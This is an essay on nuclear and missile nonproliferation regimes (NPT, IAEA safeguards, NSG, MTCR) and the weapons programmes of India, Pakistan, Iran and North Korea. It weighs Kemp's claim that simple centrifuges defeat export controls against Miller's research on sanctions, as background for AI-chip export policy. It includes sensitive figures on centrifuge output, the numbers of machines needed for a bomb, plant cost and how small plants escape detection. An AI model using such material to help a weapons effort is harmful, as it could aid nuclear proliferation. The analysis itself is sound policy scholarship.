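# Nuclear and missile nonproliferation after India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could build their own, and what it implies for AI chips

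## The treaty, the two supplier groups and the four countries

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and missile nonproliferation is the effort to stop the spread of rockets and drones that could carry them. In 1963 President John Kennedy warned that as many as twenty-five more states might build the bomb within ten years. Nine states have it now, and a tenth, South Africa, dismantled its half-dozen weapons. *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021) notes that most observers give the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 the main credit for limiting the spread.

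The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on promises and inspections. Two informal groups of exporting countries also restrict sales: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles. India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all faced these restrictions and learned to make much of what they could not buy. India, Pakistan and North Korea now have nuclear weapons, while nobody has shown that Iran does. What, if anything, held such countries back once they could make their own is now a question for AI chips too. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese firms make a growing share of the chips China uses.

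### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify, and no state that first exploded a device after that date can. India, which did so in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the definition would take a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party with a seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

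Article I commits the five nuclear-weapon states not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. Article II commits the other parties not to make or acquire them, or seek help in making them. Article III requires these non-nuclear parties to accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. It also bars every party from supplying any non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to make or process it, unless inspectors can follow the material.

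The non-nuclear states got two commitments in exchange. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises wide sharing of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

Article II does not mention enriching uranium or separating plutonium, the two processes that yield bomb material. Governments that want to do either read Article IV as protecting it. A state can therefore come close to a bomb without breaking the treaty, as long as its purpose stays peaceful and inspectors can account for the material. Specialists use the term "threshold state" for a country that could build a weapon fairly quickly but has not.

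Article X of the treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice must state what those events were. The parties kept this clause unchanged when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only state to have used it.

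### Inspectors

The IAEA checks the promise through safeguards. It audits each state's accounts of its nuclear material, installs cameras and seals, and sends inspectors. Safeguards are meant to warn other governments early enough for them to act if a state takes the material, but they cannot physically stop it from doing so.

For two decades, IAEA inspectors looked mainly at what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams in Iraq uncovered a large secret weapons programme that the agency's annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, that discovery led the IAEA's members to adopt a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States can choose whether to accept the protocol. Those that do give inspectors information about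 their whole fuel cycle, from mines to nuclear waste, and wider access, including to places they have not declared.

The protocol changes what the IAEA can conclude. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements covering all their nuclear material, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 137, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The eight states without comprehensive agreements are the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan, which admit inspectors only to particular sites.

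### Two routes to bomb material

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting the material for it. One route starts from natural uranium, of which less than one percent is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. The usual machine for this is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter uranium from the heavier. The other route uses plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

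Export controls concentrate on equipment because little else can be controlled. The basic physics is in textbooks and many countries have uranium in the ground, whereas centrifuges, reprocessing plants and suitable reactors are difficult to build and for a long time came from only a few makers. All of this equipment, however, also has peaceful uses. A centrifuge plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead produce material for dozens of weapons a year. It also uses little electricity and leaks very little, so a hidden one is hard to find.

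Governments tried to restrict access to centrifuges before the treaty existed. In 1954 the authorities in occupied West Germany turned down a Brazilian request to buy three small centrifuges, an episode that *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reconstructs from declassified files. In 1960 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed informally to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the research would stay secret but thought the attempt "worth trying".

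In February 1960 the commission's contractor Union Carbide estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce weapons-grade uranium by centrifuge. It estimated six and a half years for Israel or Brazil, and about eight for Egypt or Cuba, with help from a more advanced country. Centrifuge technology stayed secret for about fifteen years, until Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, copied designs there and took them to Pakistan.

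### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States, and India had received both for peaceful use. India described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion, a category that Article V of the NPT recognises. Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, conceded to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports the remark and traces how Kissinger's department then assembled a suppliers' club.

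The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London in 1975. France was the hardest to persuade because it was a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT, and feared that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a cartel. American officials thought Japan and West Germany would stay away if France did, so Kissinger promised France that the group would decide by consensus and that no decision would affect contracts already signed.

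That promise shaped the rules. Canada wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear sites under safeguards. France thought this amounted to imposing the NPT on states that had declined it, and the first guidelines applied safeguards only to the goods sold. A buyer could therefore run an imported reactor under inspection and one it had built itself without inspection. The members still disagreed about whether to require safeguards on all of a buyer's sites when they stopped meeting in 1978, and they did not meet again until 1991.

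Iraq's nuclear program prompted the revival of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's own history, which the IAEA circulates as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes how an unnamed NPT party bought ordinary industrial goods that no rule covered and used them to build controlled items itself. This gap had already appeared in 1978 and 1979, when British officials caught Khan's network trying to buy electrical inverters, which centrifuges need and which the original control list left out.

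Since 1992 the NSG has therefore kept two lists. The trigger list covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, enrichment plants and heavy water, and a sale of any of them triggers a demand for safeguards. The dual-use list covers industrial equipment and materials that could greatly help a bomb programme. In 2004 the members added a "catch-all", which gives governments a basis for blocking unlisted goods that the buyer may want for a weapon.

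The Nuclear Suppliers Group also adopted Canada's rule in 1992. Under its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), members should sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it has accepted safeguards on all its present and future peaceful nuclear activities. The rule does not cover contracts from before 3 April 1992 or exceptional sales that an existing plant needs to run safely. India and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states under the rule, even though both have exploded nuclear devices, so it closed most of the market to both until the group exempted India in 2008.

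The guidelines are even stricter about enrichment and reprocessing. Only NPT parties in full compliance qualify to receive the technology. Suppliers of established enrichment technology should also withhold design and manufacturing knowledge, and deliver plants on terms that do not allow the buyer to copy them. These rules are plainly meant to prevent domestic production as well as misuse of what is sold.

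The NSG has 48 member governments, no secretariat and no power to grant or refuse licences. Each government applies the guidelines through its own law, and any change to them needs unanimous consent. According to the IAEA document, members have refused few NPT parties anything on the lists, and nearly all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The NSG has an interest in presenting itself as lenient, but this account fits its rules, which let most countries buy and were always going to restrict a few countries most.

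George Vest, the State Department official who had handled much of the diplomacy, reported to Kissinger in January 1976 that the first guidelines, then new, closed many loopholes but would not prevent "indigenous" development.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Missiles have no equivalent of the NPT. No general treaty forbids states to build, own or sell them, and the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, which 130 states have subscribed to, is voluntary. The seven leading industrial democracies set up the MTCR in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It is, by its own description, "an informal political understanding", and its rules apply only to exports.

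The MTCR's strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, its major parts, such as stages, engines and guidance sets, and the factories that make them. The category includes rockets for launching satellites, because much of the technology is the same, but not aircraft with a pilot on board. For Category I goods, the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set "a strong presumption to deny", whatever the buyer's stated purpose. Members may still approve a sale on rare occasions, but they may never export the factories. Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, many of them with civilian uses, and some smaller missiles. Members license these exports case by case.

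Under the guidelines, the decision to sell remains the "sole and sovereign judgement" of each government. The regime has no inspectors, court or penalties of its own. When one member has refused a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before making the same sale, which works only if members report their refusals. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office found that 65 percent of members did not report refusals on time. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites this figure in calling for better reporting.

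Any punishment comes from national law. The United States has imposed sanctions over MTCR-listed goods, including on China, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017). Governments can also use their discretion to loosen the rules. The Center reports that in July 2020 the United States decided to treat some slower Category I drones as Category II, partly to sell more of them.

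It can even be unclear who follows the rules. China never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime but agreed to follow its guidelines. The Center dates that agreement to 1992, and the Arms Control Association dates it to 2004. Because the regime is not a treaty, there is no ratification to settle the date.

The Arms Control Association lists eight countries whose ballistic missile programmes the Missile Technology Control Regime is credited with hindering: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Syria. The list does not include India, Pakistan, Iran or North Korea. India has been a member of the regime since 2016 and already had long-range missiles in service when it joined.

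### What a refusal can change

Supplier denial means refusing to sell a state the equipment, material or know-how it needs for a weapon or another controlled technology. Indigenous capability is the ability to make the controlled item at home in useful numbers, though the state need not be self-sufficient. Pakistan still needed foreign suppliers after Khan stole centrifuge designs, and Burr describes how its programme kept buying dual-use equipment abroad through secret networks to get working centrifuges. A single working centrifuge does not count as a capability because it produces almost nothing.

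Denying a country an item stops being effective once the country can get it despite suppliers' refusal to sell. This happens at different times for different items. A country may build its own centrifuges for years while still seeking the metal for them abroad.

A refusal can affect whether and when a state gets an item, how good the item is, and how many the state has. The Union Carbide estimates of 1960 all concerned time, and nobody involved in the decision to classify the centrifuge expected secrecy to last for ever. A state that works from old drawings and second-rate parts tends to end up with slower or less reliable machines than it could have bought. The number of centrifuges running and how well each performs determine whether a country needs weeks or years to accumulate enough bomb material for one weapon.

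Once a country can build its own weapons, denial no longer affects whether it gets them, but the other three effects can persist for decades. One analyst can therefore say that export controls failed in Pakistan while another says they worked, and both can have their facts right. Capability is also distinct from behaviour. Restraint here means that a state does not test, produce, deploy or export something it could, so a state that cannot build a missile shows no restraint by not selling one.

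### The four countries

India and Pakistan never signed the treaty, so they broke no promise under it when they built weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and later left. Iran has been a party from the start, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974, three days before India's nuclear test.

Iran's position is also the least settled. In June 2025 Israel attacked several of its nuclear sites and the United States attacked three (IAEA, 2026). In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of military attack, but reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора*, by the Russian journalist Dmitry Tserkovny (2026), reports that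 later that month an Iranian legislator announced that bills to leave the NPT were registered in parliament and that members were willing to pass them.

In the table, "long-range" means a design range of roughly 1,000 kilometres or more, well beyond the MTCR threshold. The production dates for India, Pakistan and North Korea are approximate because these countries made their first material in secret or without announcing it.

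| | India | Pakistan | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty status | Never joined | Never joined | Party since 1970 | Joined 1985, announced withdrawal 2003 |
| First home-made bomb material or reactor fuel | Plutonium, mid-1960s | Enriched uranium, around 1980 | Low-enriched uranium, 2006 | Plutonium, around 1990 |
| First nuclear test | 1974 | 1998 | None | 2006 |
| First home-made long-range missile flown | Agni, 1989 | Ghauri, 1998 | Shahab-3, 1998 | Nodong, 1993 |
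| Position in December 2026 | Nuclear-armed; in the MTCR; outside the NSG but able to buy for its inspected civilian plants | Nuclear-armed; outside both supplier groups | No known weapon; nuclear sites bombed in 2025; monitoring talks stalled; bills to leave the NPT before parliament | Nuclear-armed; UN resolutions forbid anyone to supply it with NSG-listed goods |

The four countries' "home-made" programs all needed foreign technology to get started. India's first plutonium came from the Canadian reactor. Pakistan's centrifuges were based on Dutch and German designs, and Iran's were based on Pakistan's, since Khan's network sold Tehran drawings and parts. Pakistan's Ghauri missile and Iran's Shahab-3 are both versions of North Korea's Nodong, which was developed from Soviet Scud technology. In several cases the technology came from another country that suppliers had refused, which had joined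 neither supplier group and had no reason to follow their rules.

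## The view that supplier controls run out and motives decide

All four countries started with foreign technology, but later states may not need it. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, draws on the history of the gas centrifuge to argue that nearly every state can now build a basic one without foreign help and without materials that export controls can block. If he is right, supplier denial no longer decides who can make bomb material, and armed and unarmed states differ mainly in whether their governments want the bomb.

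### Twenty centrifuge programmes

Kemp looked at every country known to have acquired centrifuges, whereas most studies of proliferation start from the latest cases, which in recent decades have involved smuggling. His chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (Sokolski, 2014) lists twenty: Australia, Brazil, Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Italy, Japan, Libya, the Netherlands, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen national programmes, including Pakistan's and Iran's.

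Seventeen of the twenty began with small, simple machines, and fourteen developed them to a standard suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. Summaries of the article differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* also gives fourteen countries, but out of 21 programmes, and Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts thirteen unaided countries in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. The argument holds with either count, but depends more on what "without foreign assistance" means, because nearly all the later programmes worked from the same published design.

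That design came from the Soviet Union. American engineers had failed to make a reliable centrifuge during the Second World War, and the United States dropped the method in 1944. Austrian and German prisoners of the Soviets then solved the problem with three changes, which Wellerstein (2012) describes in *Zippe's Centrifuges*. They stood the rotor, the spinning tube, on a needle point, where it turned with almost no friction. They fitted loose bearings so that it could settle around its own centre of mass, and they drove it with an electromagnetic field, as in an electric motor. None of these changes required special materials. One of the prisoners, Gernot Zippe, repeated the work at the University of Virginia after his release, and the US government published his reports between 1958 and 1960.

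The secrecy agreement of 1960 therefore came too late to keep the basic centrifuge secret. Khan later stole a more advanced European design. According to Kemp's chapter, new programmes followed in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, almost all based on Zippe's reports. So most of the "unaided" countries did without hired experts and smuggled parts, but few worked out the centrifuge for themselves. This hardly weakens Kemp's claim about the present, since nobody can withdraw the reports.

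The centrifuge teams were small. The American and British programmes that began in 1960 each had no more than fifteen technical staff, who knew almost nothing about centrifuges and had roughly the equipment of a college workshop. Both had a design ready for mass production in about fifteen months. Across the programmes with known dates, the average was 25 months, give or take 11. Australia was the slowest, at almost six years, but its team started with three people and never had more than six.

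A bomb takes thousands of such machines. Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units, which reflect how much uranium it processes and how far it enriches that uranium. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, about enough for a first implosion bomb, takes roughly 4,800 units if the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste. A simple West German machine of 1959 produced about 0.9 units a year. Kemp's round figure of 5,000 machines for a bomb a year comes from these numbers.

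A workshop making twenty machines a day could build 5,000 in a year, and Kemp thinks 15 to 30 workers might be enough. The British hired milkmen to assemble parts for their pilot plant. The machines would cost less than $10 million at the 1959 West German price, which was about $1,800 each in 2012 dollars. A passage from the 2014 article, reproduced by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, gives the cost of a whole plant as little as $20 million. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

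### Pakistan's slower route

Pakistan is Kemp's main example of a country that foreign technology may have held back. Advanced designs are appealing because a centrifuge's output rises in proportion to the length of its rotor and, in practice, with about the square of its speed (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, 2008). But a long rotor has natural bending frequencies, and vibration can wreck it as it accelerates through them. Joining several short tubes with flexible bellows damps the vibration but makes the machine more complicated. The simplest designs use one short tube and never spin fast enough to reach its bending frequencies.

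Khan brought home drawings for a centrifuge with bellows. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the drawings were incomplete and that Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simple single-tube centrifuge and had to redo its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani design took six years, compared with an average of two for simple home-grown ones. According to Kemp, the finished centrifuge also performed worse than those that independent programmes usually built.

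This is good evidence that stolen blueprints can be a poor shortcut, but weaker evidence that Pakistan would have had a working centrifuge in two years by itself. Australia spent almost six years on its own centrifuge, so staffing can matter as much as the drawings, and Montgomery also blames rivalry between Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* contradicts Kemp, saying that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea "did not have the indigenous abilities" to make centrifuges and therefore bought abroad.

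Kemp replies that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all had centrifuge programmes before any outsider helped them, and that most such programmes would almost certainly have succeeded without that help. But their governments evidently saw some advantage in buying outside help, and Iraq's experience suggests why. Wood and colleagues, including Kemp, write that the Iraqi programme "floundered at first" and built a working machine only with the help of German engineers.

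### Why export lists miss the simple machine

Kemp's argument against relying on supplier controls runs roughly as follows:

1. The centrifuge a state needs for a few bombs has stood still since about 1960 (AI chips, by contrast, keep improving).
2. Engineering skill, machine tools and published information have improved almost everywhere since then.
3. The inputs for a simple centrifuge have therefore become too ordinary for export lists to catch.
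4. Other governments will often fail to notice a small plant in time to stop it.
5. So for most states the decision to build weapons rests on what they want and how well they can organise the work, and policy should address what they want.

The first two steps are fairly well supported. Kemp told MIT News that the technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s, but his chapter gives a later date, with nearly every country able to get the technology and information by the end of the 1990s. The difference matters for Pakistan, which began its programme in the 1970s, but not for a state starting today.

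On the third step, Kemp identifies rotor materials and electrical drives as the most tightly controlled inputs. Export lists cover tubes already shaped into rotors but not the unshaped metal, and most countries could obtain the tools to shape it. The lists also cover special high-speed drives, but the British ran their first centrifuges on hi-fi amplifiers. A government can use the catch-all rule of 2004 to stop a sale of ordinary metal or amplifiers only if it already suspects the buyer, so the third step depends on the fourth.

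A small centrifuge plant looks like any other industrial building. Wood and colleagues put its power use at about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food services facility, compared with 10,000 for the older gaseous-diffusion plants. Infrared cameras cannot distinguish it from other buildings, and the traces of gas it leaks are undetectable more than a few kilometres away. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957. Although American intelligence watched the Soviet programme closely, it learned of the plant only about 34 years later, after the country collapsed. Kemp reports that Libya's programme escaped notice for about sixteen years, and that much of what the United States then learned came from watching Libya's dealings with Khan's smuggling network.

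However, the Soviet Union was a closed superpower, and no inspector was checking its uranium. A secret enrichment plant needs a supply of uranium. Levin, Powers and Von Halle judged in *Nth Power Evaluation* (1964) that adequate inspection would probably rule out a secret centrifuge plant in a country with no ore of its own. A state with ore that has accepted the Additional Protocol, which covers mines, would have to hide its mining as well. Kemp's examples show that outsiders can miss a plant for decades, but they are weaker evidence of the odds under modern inspection.

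Governments could also try to keep centrifuges out of civilian nuclear programmes, for instance by guaranteeing fuel supplies or requiring several countries to own each plant jointly. Kemp doubts that this would deter states much more, because the added deterrence is the chance of detection multiplied by the extra political penalty for breaking the rule. The chance is small if a state can hide a plant, and the extra penalty is small because the state already faces a heavy one for violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A jointly owned plant might also give a state cover for training engineers who could then work on a secret one.

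### From a centrifuge to a bomb

Kemp's averages measure the time a state takes to develop a centrifuge ready for mass production. The state must still build thousands of them, run them together reliably, make uranium gas to feed them, turn the enriched uranium into metal and build a weapon. Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka, in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, regard the simplest uranium bomb as easy to make once a state has the uranium, so building the weapon may add little time, and how long the enrichment plant takes is more uncertain.

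Kemp's article draws support from formerly secret American and British government studies. The 1964 evaluation, which Levin and colleagues at Union Carbide wrote to replace the company's 1960 estimates, is a study of this kind, but it supports him only in part. They concluded that every country they considered could enrich uranium in a small centrifuge plant. But they expected the least industrial countries to need foreign advisers, ready-made centrifuges and almost all the other equipment, and moderately industrial countries to import some of the hardware. They did not consider Zippe's original machine feasible even for a plant producing 50 kilograms a year. They also thought continued secrecy and export controls "highly desirable".

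The analysts also estimated a far higher cost than Kemp did. A complete facility using one of the better machines would cost about $43.5 million to build, or more than $300 million in 2012 prices, though it would produce more uranium than Kemp's plant and include the feed and metal works. The analysts thought more advanced centrifuges might cut costs by up to 75 percent. Kemp can fairly answer that many countries the analysts would have called unindustrial in 1964 now have engineering firms and computer-controlled tools. This is plausible for much of the world, but it is an inference from general progress. Most of the unaided programmes Kemp timed belonged to industrial countries or to large states with substantial scientific establishments.

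The choice of cases also favours success, because a study of countries that acquired centrifuges leaves out any that tried quietly and gave up. Counting those failures, the true average time is probably longer than 25 months. Secrecy could also bias the record the other way, by hiding programmes that worked. The list does include one clear failure, Libya. Kemp says its programme never succeeded, with or without Khan's help, because the country could not organise a stable development effort.

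No country is known to have gone from a simple home-grown centrifuge to a first bomb, the route that Kemp says almost anyone could take. Ten of the countries in the twenty cases have built nuclear weapons, but on the public record only Pakistan made its first bomb with centrifuge uranium, and it used the stolen centrifuge design. The others began with plutonium or enriched their uranium by other methods. The Soviet Union later made weapons material with simple centrifuges on a large scale, so the route is physically possible, but whether a poor or badly run state could complete it is untested.

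### Capable states that abstain

The other ten countries on the list have never had a nuclear weapon. The political scientist Jacques Hymans had asked in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), in a line Montgomery quotes, "Why are there so few nuclear weapons states?" The number of states able to build the bomb has kept growing, but the number that have built it has barely changed. If lack of ability had been the main thing holding states back, the two numbers should have risen together. Hymans looked for the answer in the identities and emotions of national leaders.

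Kemp's own explanation is more conventional. He told MIT News that most states that could build nuclear weapons seem satisfied with having the option. They value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, they face no threat that would justify losing those ties, and many regard giving up nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible country. He sees the greatest danger in states that are isolated, such as North Korea, that believe they have made enemies of the superpowers, such as Iran, or whose survival is at stake.

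Showing that a state could have built a bomb does not show why it refrained. Inspections, fear of attack, alliances and expense could each explain the gap that Hymans pointed out, and if all of these count as "motives", no case could contradict the theory that motives decide. Kemp's article leaves the causes of abstention to others, as Jenkins notes. Jenkins guesses that parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty value the protection it gives them against their neighbours' ambitions, and that a latecomer cannot be sure of getting the bomb unharmed.

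States that began pursuing nuclear weapons and then stopped provide better evidence. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany, which explored nuclear weapons, and Brazil and Argentina, which went somewhat further. In each case, the lack of a clear reason to continue appears to have mattered a good deal, though Montgomery warns that a lack of motivation is inherently hard to study. Sweden and Australia both had centrifuge programmes and industrial economies, so a lack of skill probably does not explain why they stopped.

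Wanting the bomb and being able to build it may also be connected. Montgomery cites research finding that personal dictatorships, other than military ones, pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they run their programmes badly. Building a centrifuge also takes tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by doing the work and cannot get from published reports. The claim that "nearly any state could do it" may therefore be true of states like Sweden that do not want the bomb, but much less true of some that do. Kemp partly agrees. He calls the ability to run a research programme the remaining "hard part" and told MIT News that technology barriers can make a state's internal problems worse.

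For the same reason, he does not want to abolish export controls. Nextgov reports that he thinks they still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb. Controls can also affect whether a government seeks a bomb at all. Even a modest delay or added cost, which a determined government would work around, may lead a government that only half wants a bomb to give up.

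Instead of heavier controls, Kemp proposes security guarantees for threatened states, progress by the nuclear powers towards disarmament, and a stronger stigma against acquiring the bomb. The record of such efforts is mixed. By Kemp's account, diplomatic pressure ended the weapons programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on an outside protector for their security, but failed with Pakistan and Iran. Persuasion has thus worked best on states that needed something from the country persuading them. Kemp concedes that the larger changes he wants in foreign policy "are unlikely to happen easily".

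## The view that controls still work after home production begins

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the Dartmouth political scientist Nicholas Miller, explains why American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan but not Pakistan and Iran. Miller argues that the threat of sanctions works mostly before a programme exists, on governments that have a lot to lose. The threat acts on what a government wants, so it can still work on a country that no longer needs foreign suppliers. Montgomery defends controls for their effect on efforts to build weapons, arguing that technology that gets past them is hard to use and that buying it exposes the buyer.

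### Why sanctions look less effective than they are

Once a country has begun a weapons programme, American sanctions rarely stop it. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller counted three successes in 22 cases, or about 14 percent. The failures include sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982, on Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and on North Korea since 2002. In a discussion of the book, *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the reviewer Matthew Fuhrmann points out that you can't judge a speed limit only by the number of tickets police write, because drivers who slow down to avoid a fine never get one.

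A made-up example shows how the count can mislead. Suppose twenty governments each value having a bomb at 5 points. Under sanctions, sixteen of them would lose 10 points, because they rely on American trade, aid or troops, and the other four would lose only 2. If nobody expects sanctions, all twenty start a programme. If everybody expects them, only the four do. The United States then punishes the four, and none of them stops, because each had already accepted the loss of 2 points. Sanctions have failed in every case where they were imposed, although the threat of them prevented sixteen programmes.

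This is a selection effect, because the governments that end up under sanctions are mostly the ones that sanctions hurt least. A few may still give in because they misjudged the cost. If other countries unexpectedly joined in and raised the cost to 6 for one of the four governments, that government would stop, and the recorded success rate would be one in four. Miller explains the real successes this way. South Korea and Taiwan started before the American threat was credible, so they did not expect a high cost. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down when many countries joined the sanctions.

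Miller tested the argument using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He measured dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country. The threat of sanctions became credible around 1976, when Congress began to write penalties into law instead of leaving them to each president. After that, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This holds even after accounting for NPT ratification, which separately lowers the odds that a country will pursue them.

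Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq have persisted in starting one since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a profile from his time at Brown University. Neither country depended much on the United States. Several of the earlier programmes belonged to countries friendly to the United States, and *Our War Against Nuclear War* (The Dish, 2014) quotes Miller as listing South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Israel and France. Miller (2014) concluded in his doctoral thesis that the deterrent effect of sanctions "largely accounts for" the decline in proliferation over time.

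### Other reasons for not starting

The sixteen governments in the example all wanted a bomb, but the record of sanctions would look the same if none of them had. To credit the threat of sanctions, Miller has to show that real governments would otherwise have started weapons programs. Other changes in the 1970s could also have discouraged them, since the Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and the main nuclear suppliers first met in 1975. Fuhrmann suspects that the treaty explains part of what Miller attributes to American law, and another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, raises the same doubt about the suppliers' group.

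Miller replies that the treaty did little by itself at first. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, and most of the countries that worried Washington did not ratify it initially. Supplier controls also cannot easily explain why programmes stopped appearing among America's friends but not elsewhere, since Japan, the major European exporters and the Soviet Union all belonged to the suppliers' group. Miller cites Kemp's work and doubts that export controls achieve much without penalties to back them. His evidence therefore supports punishing states that seek the bomb more than refusing to sell to them.

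Alliances are harder to rule out. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) explains states' choices by the threats they face, their strength relative to adversaries, and the protection of allies. A state that feels safe may need no other reason to abstain. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

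Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops and military aid, so it cannot fully separate the effect of protection from fear of sanctions. A country that hosts American troops has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington and also less need for a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan had American protection before 1976 and sought the bomb anyway, which supports Miller's emphasis on sanctions. But he acknowledges in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024) that they did so when that protection seemed to be weakening. For an ally, the heaviest penalty may also be losing the alliance. Bell et al. (2023) list defence commitments, troops, arms transfers and sanctions as tools of the same American policy, so it may be impossible to tell how much each contributed.

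The treaty may also have created a norm against the bomb. According to a 2016 memo for the Stanton Foundation, most academic accounts of why states seek nuclear weapons treat the treaty as irrelevant or marginal. Ratification matters more in Miller's own statistics, but they have a selection problem too, since a government that does not want the bomb will find it easier to ratify. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, gives Moscow part of the credit. He thinks the two superpowers worked together against proliferation because, if either had let its friends arm, the other would have done the same.

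American law probably achieved less than the fall from nearly a dozen new programmes to two suggests. Many of the governments that most wanted a bomb had started before 1976, which left fewer to deter. South Korea and Taiwan are still good evidence, because both were in serious danger, had begun work and stopped under American pressure. Even in these cases, Macdonald notes, Miller has fuller records of American decisions than of how the two governments judged American threats. Taiwan, for example, may have believed earlier warnings but continued because it thought it could hide the work, or because it feared that Washington would abandon it anyway.

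### The countries the threat did not stop

India exploded its device in 1974, two years before the American laws, and Pakistan had also started its weapons program by then. Iran and North Korea depended too little on the United States for American sanctions alone to hurt them much. Miller's theory does not predict that the threat of sanctions would work in any of these cases, so they do not refute it, but they limit its value because the threat works best on countries that already have close ties to the United States.

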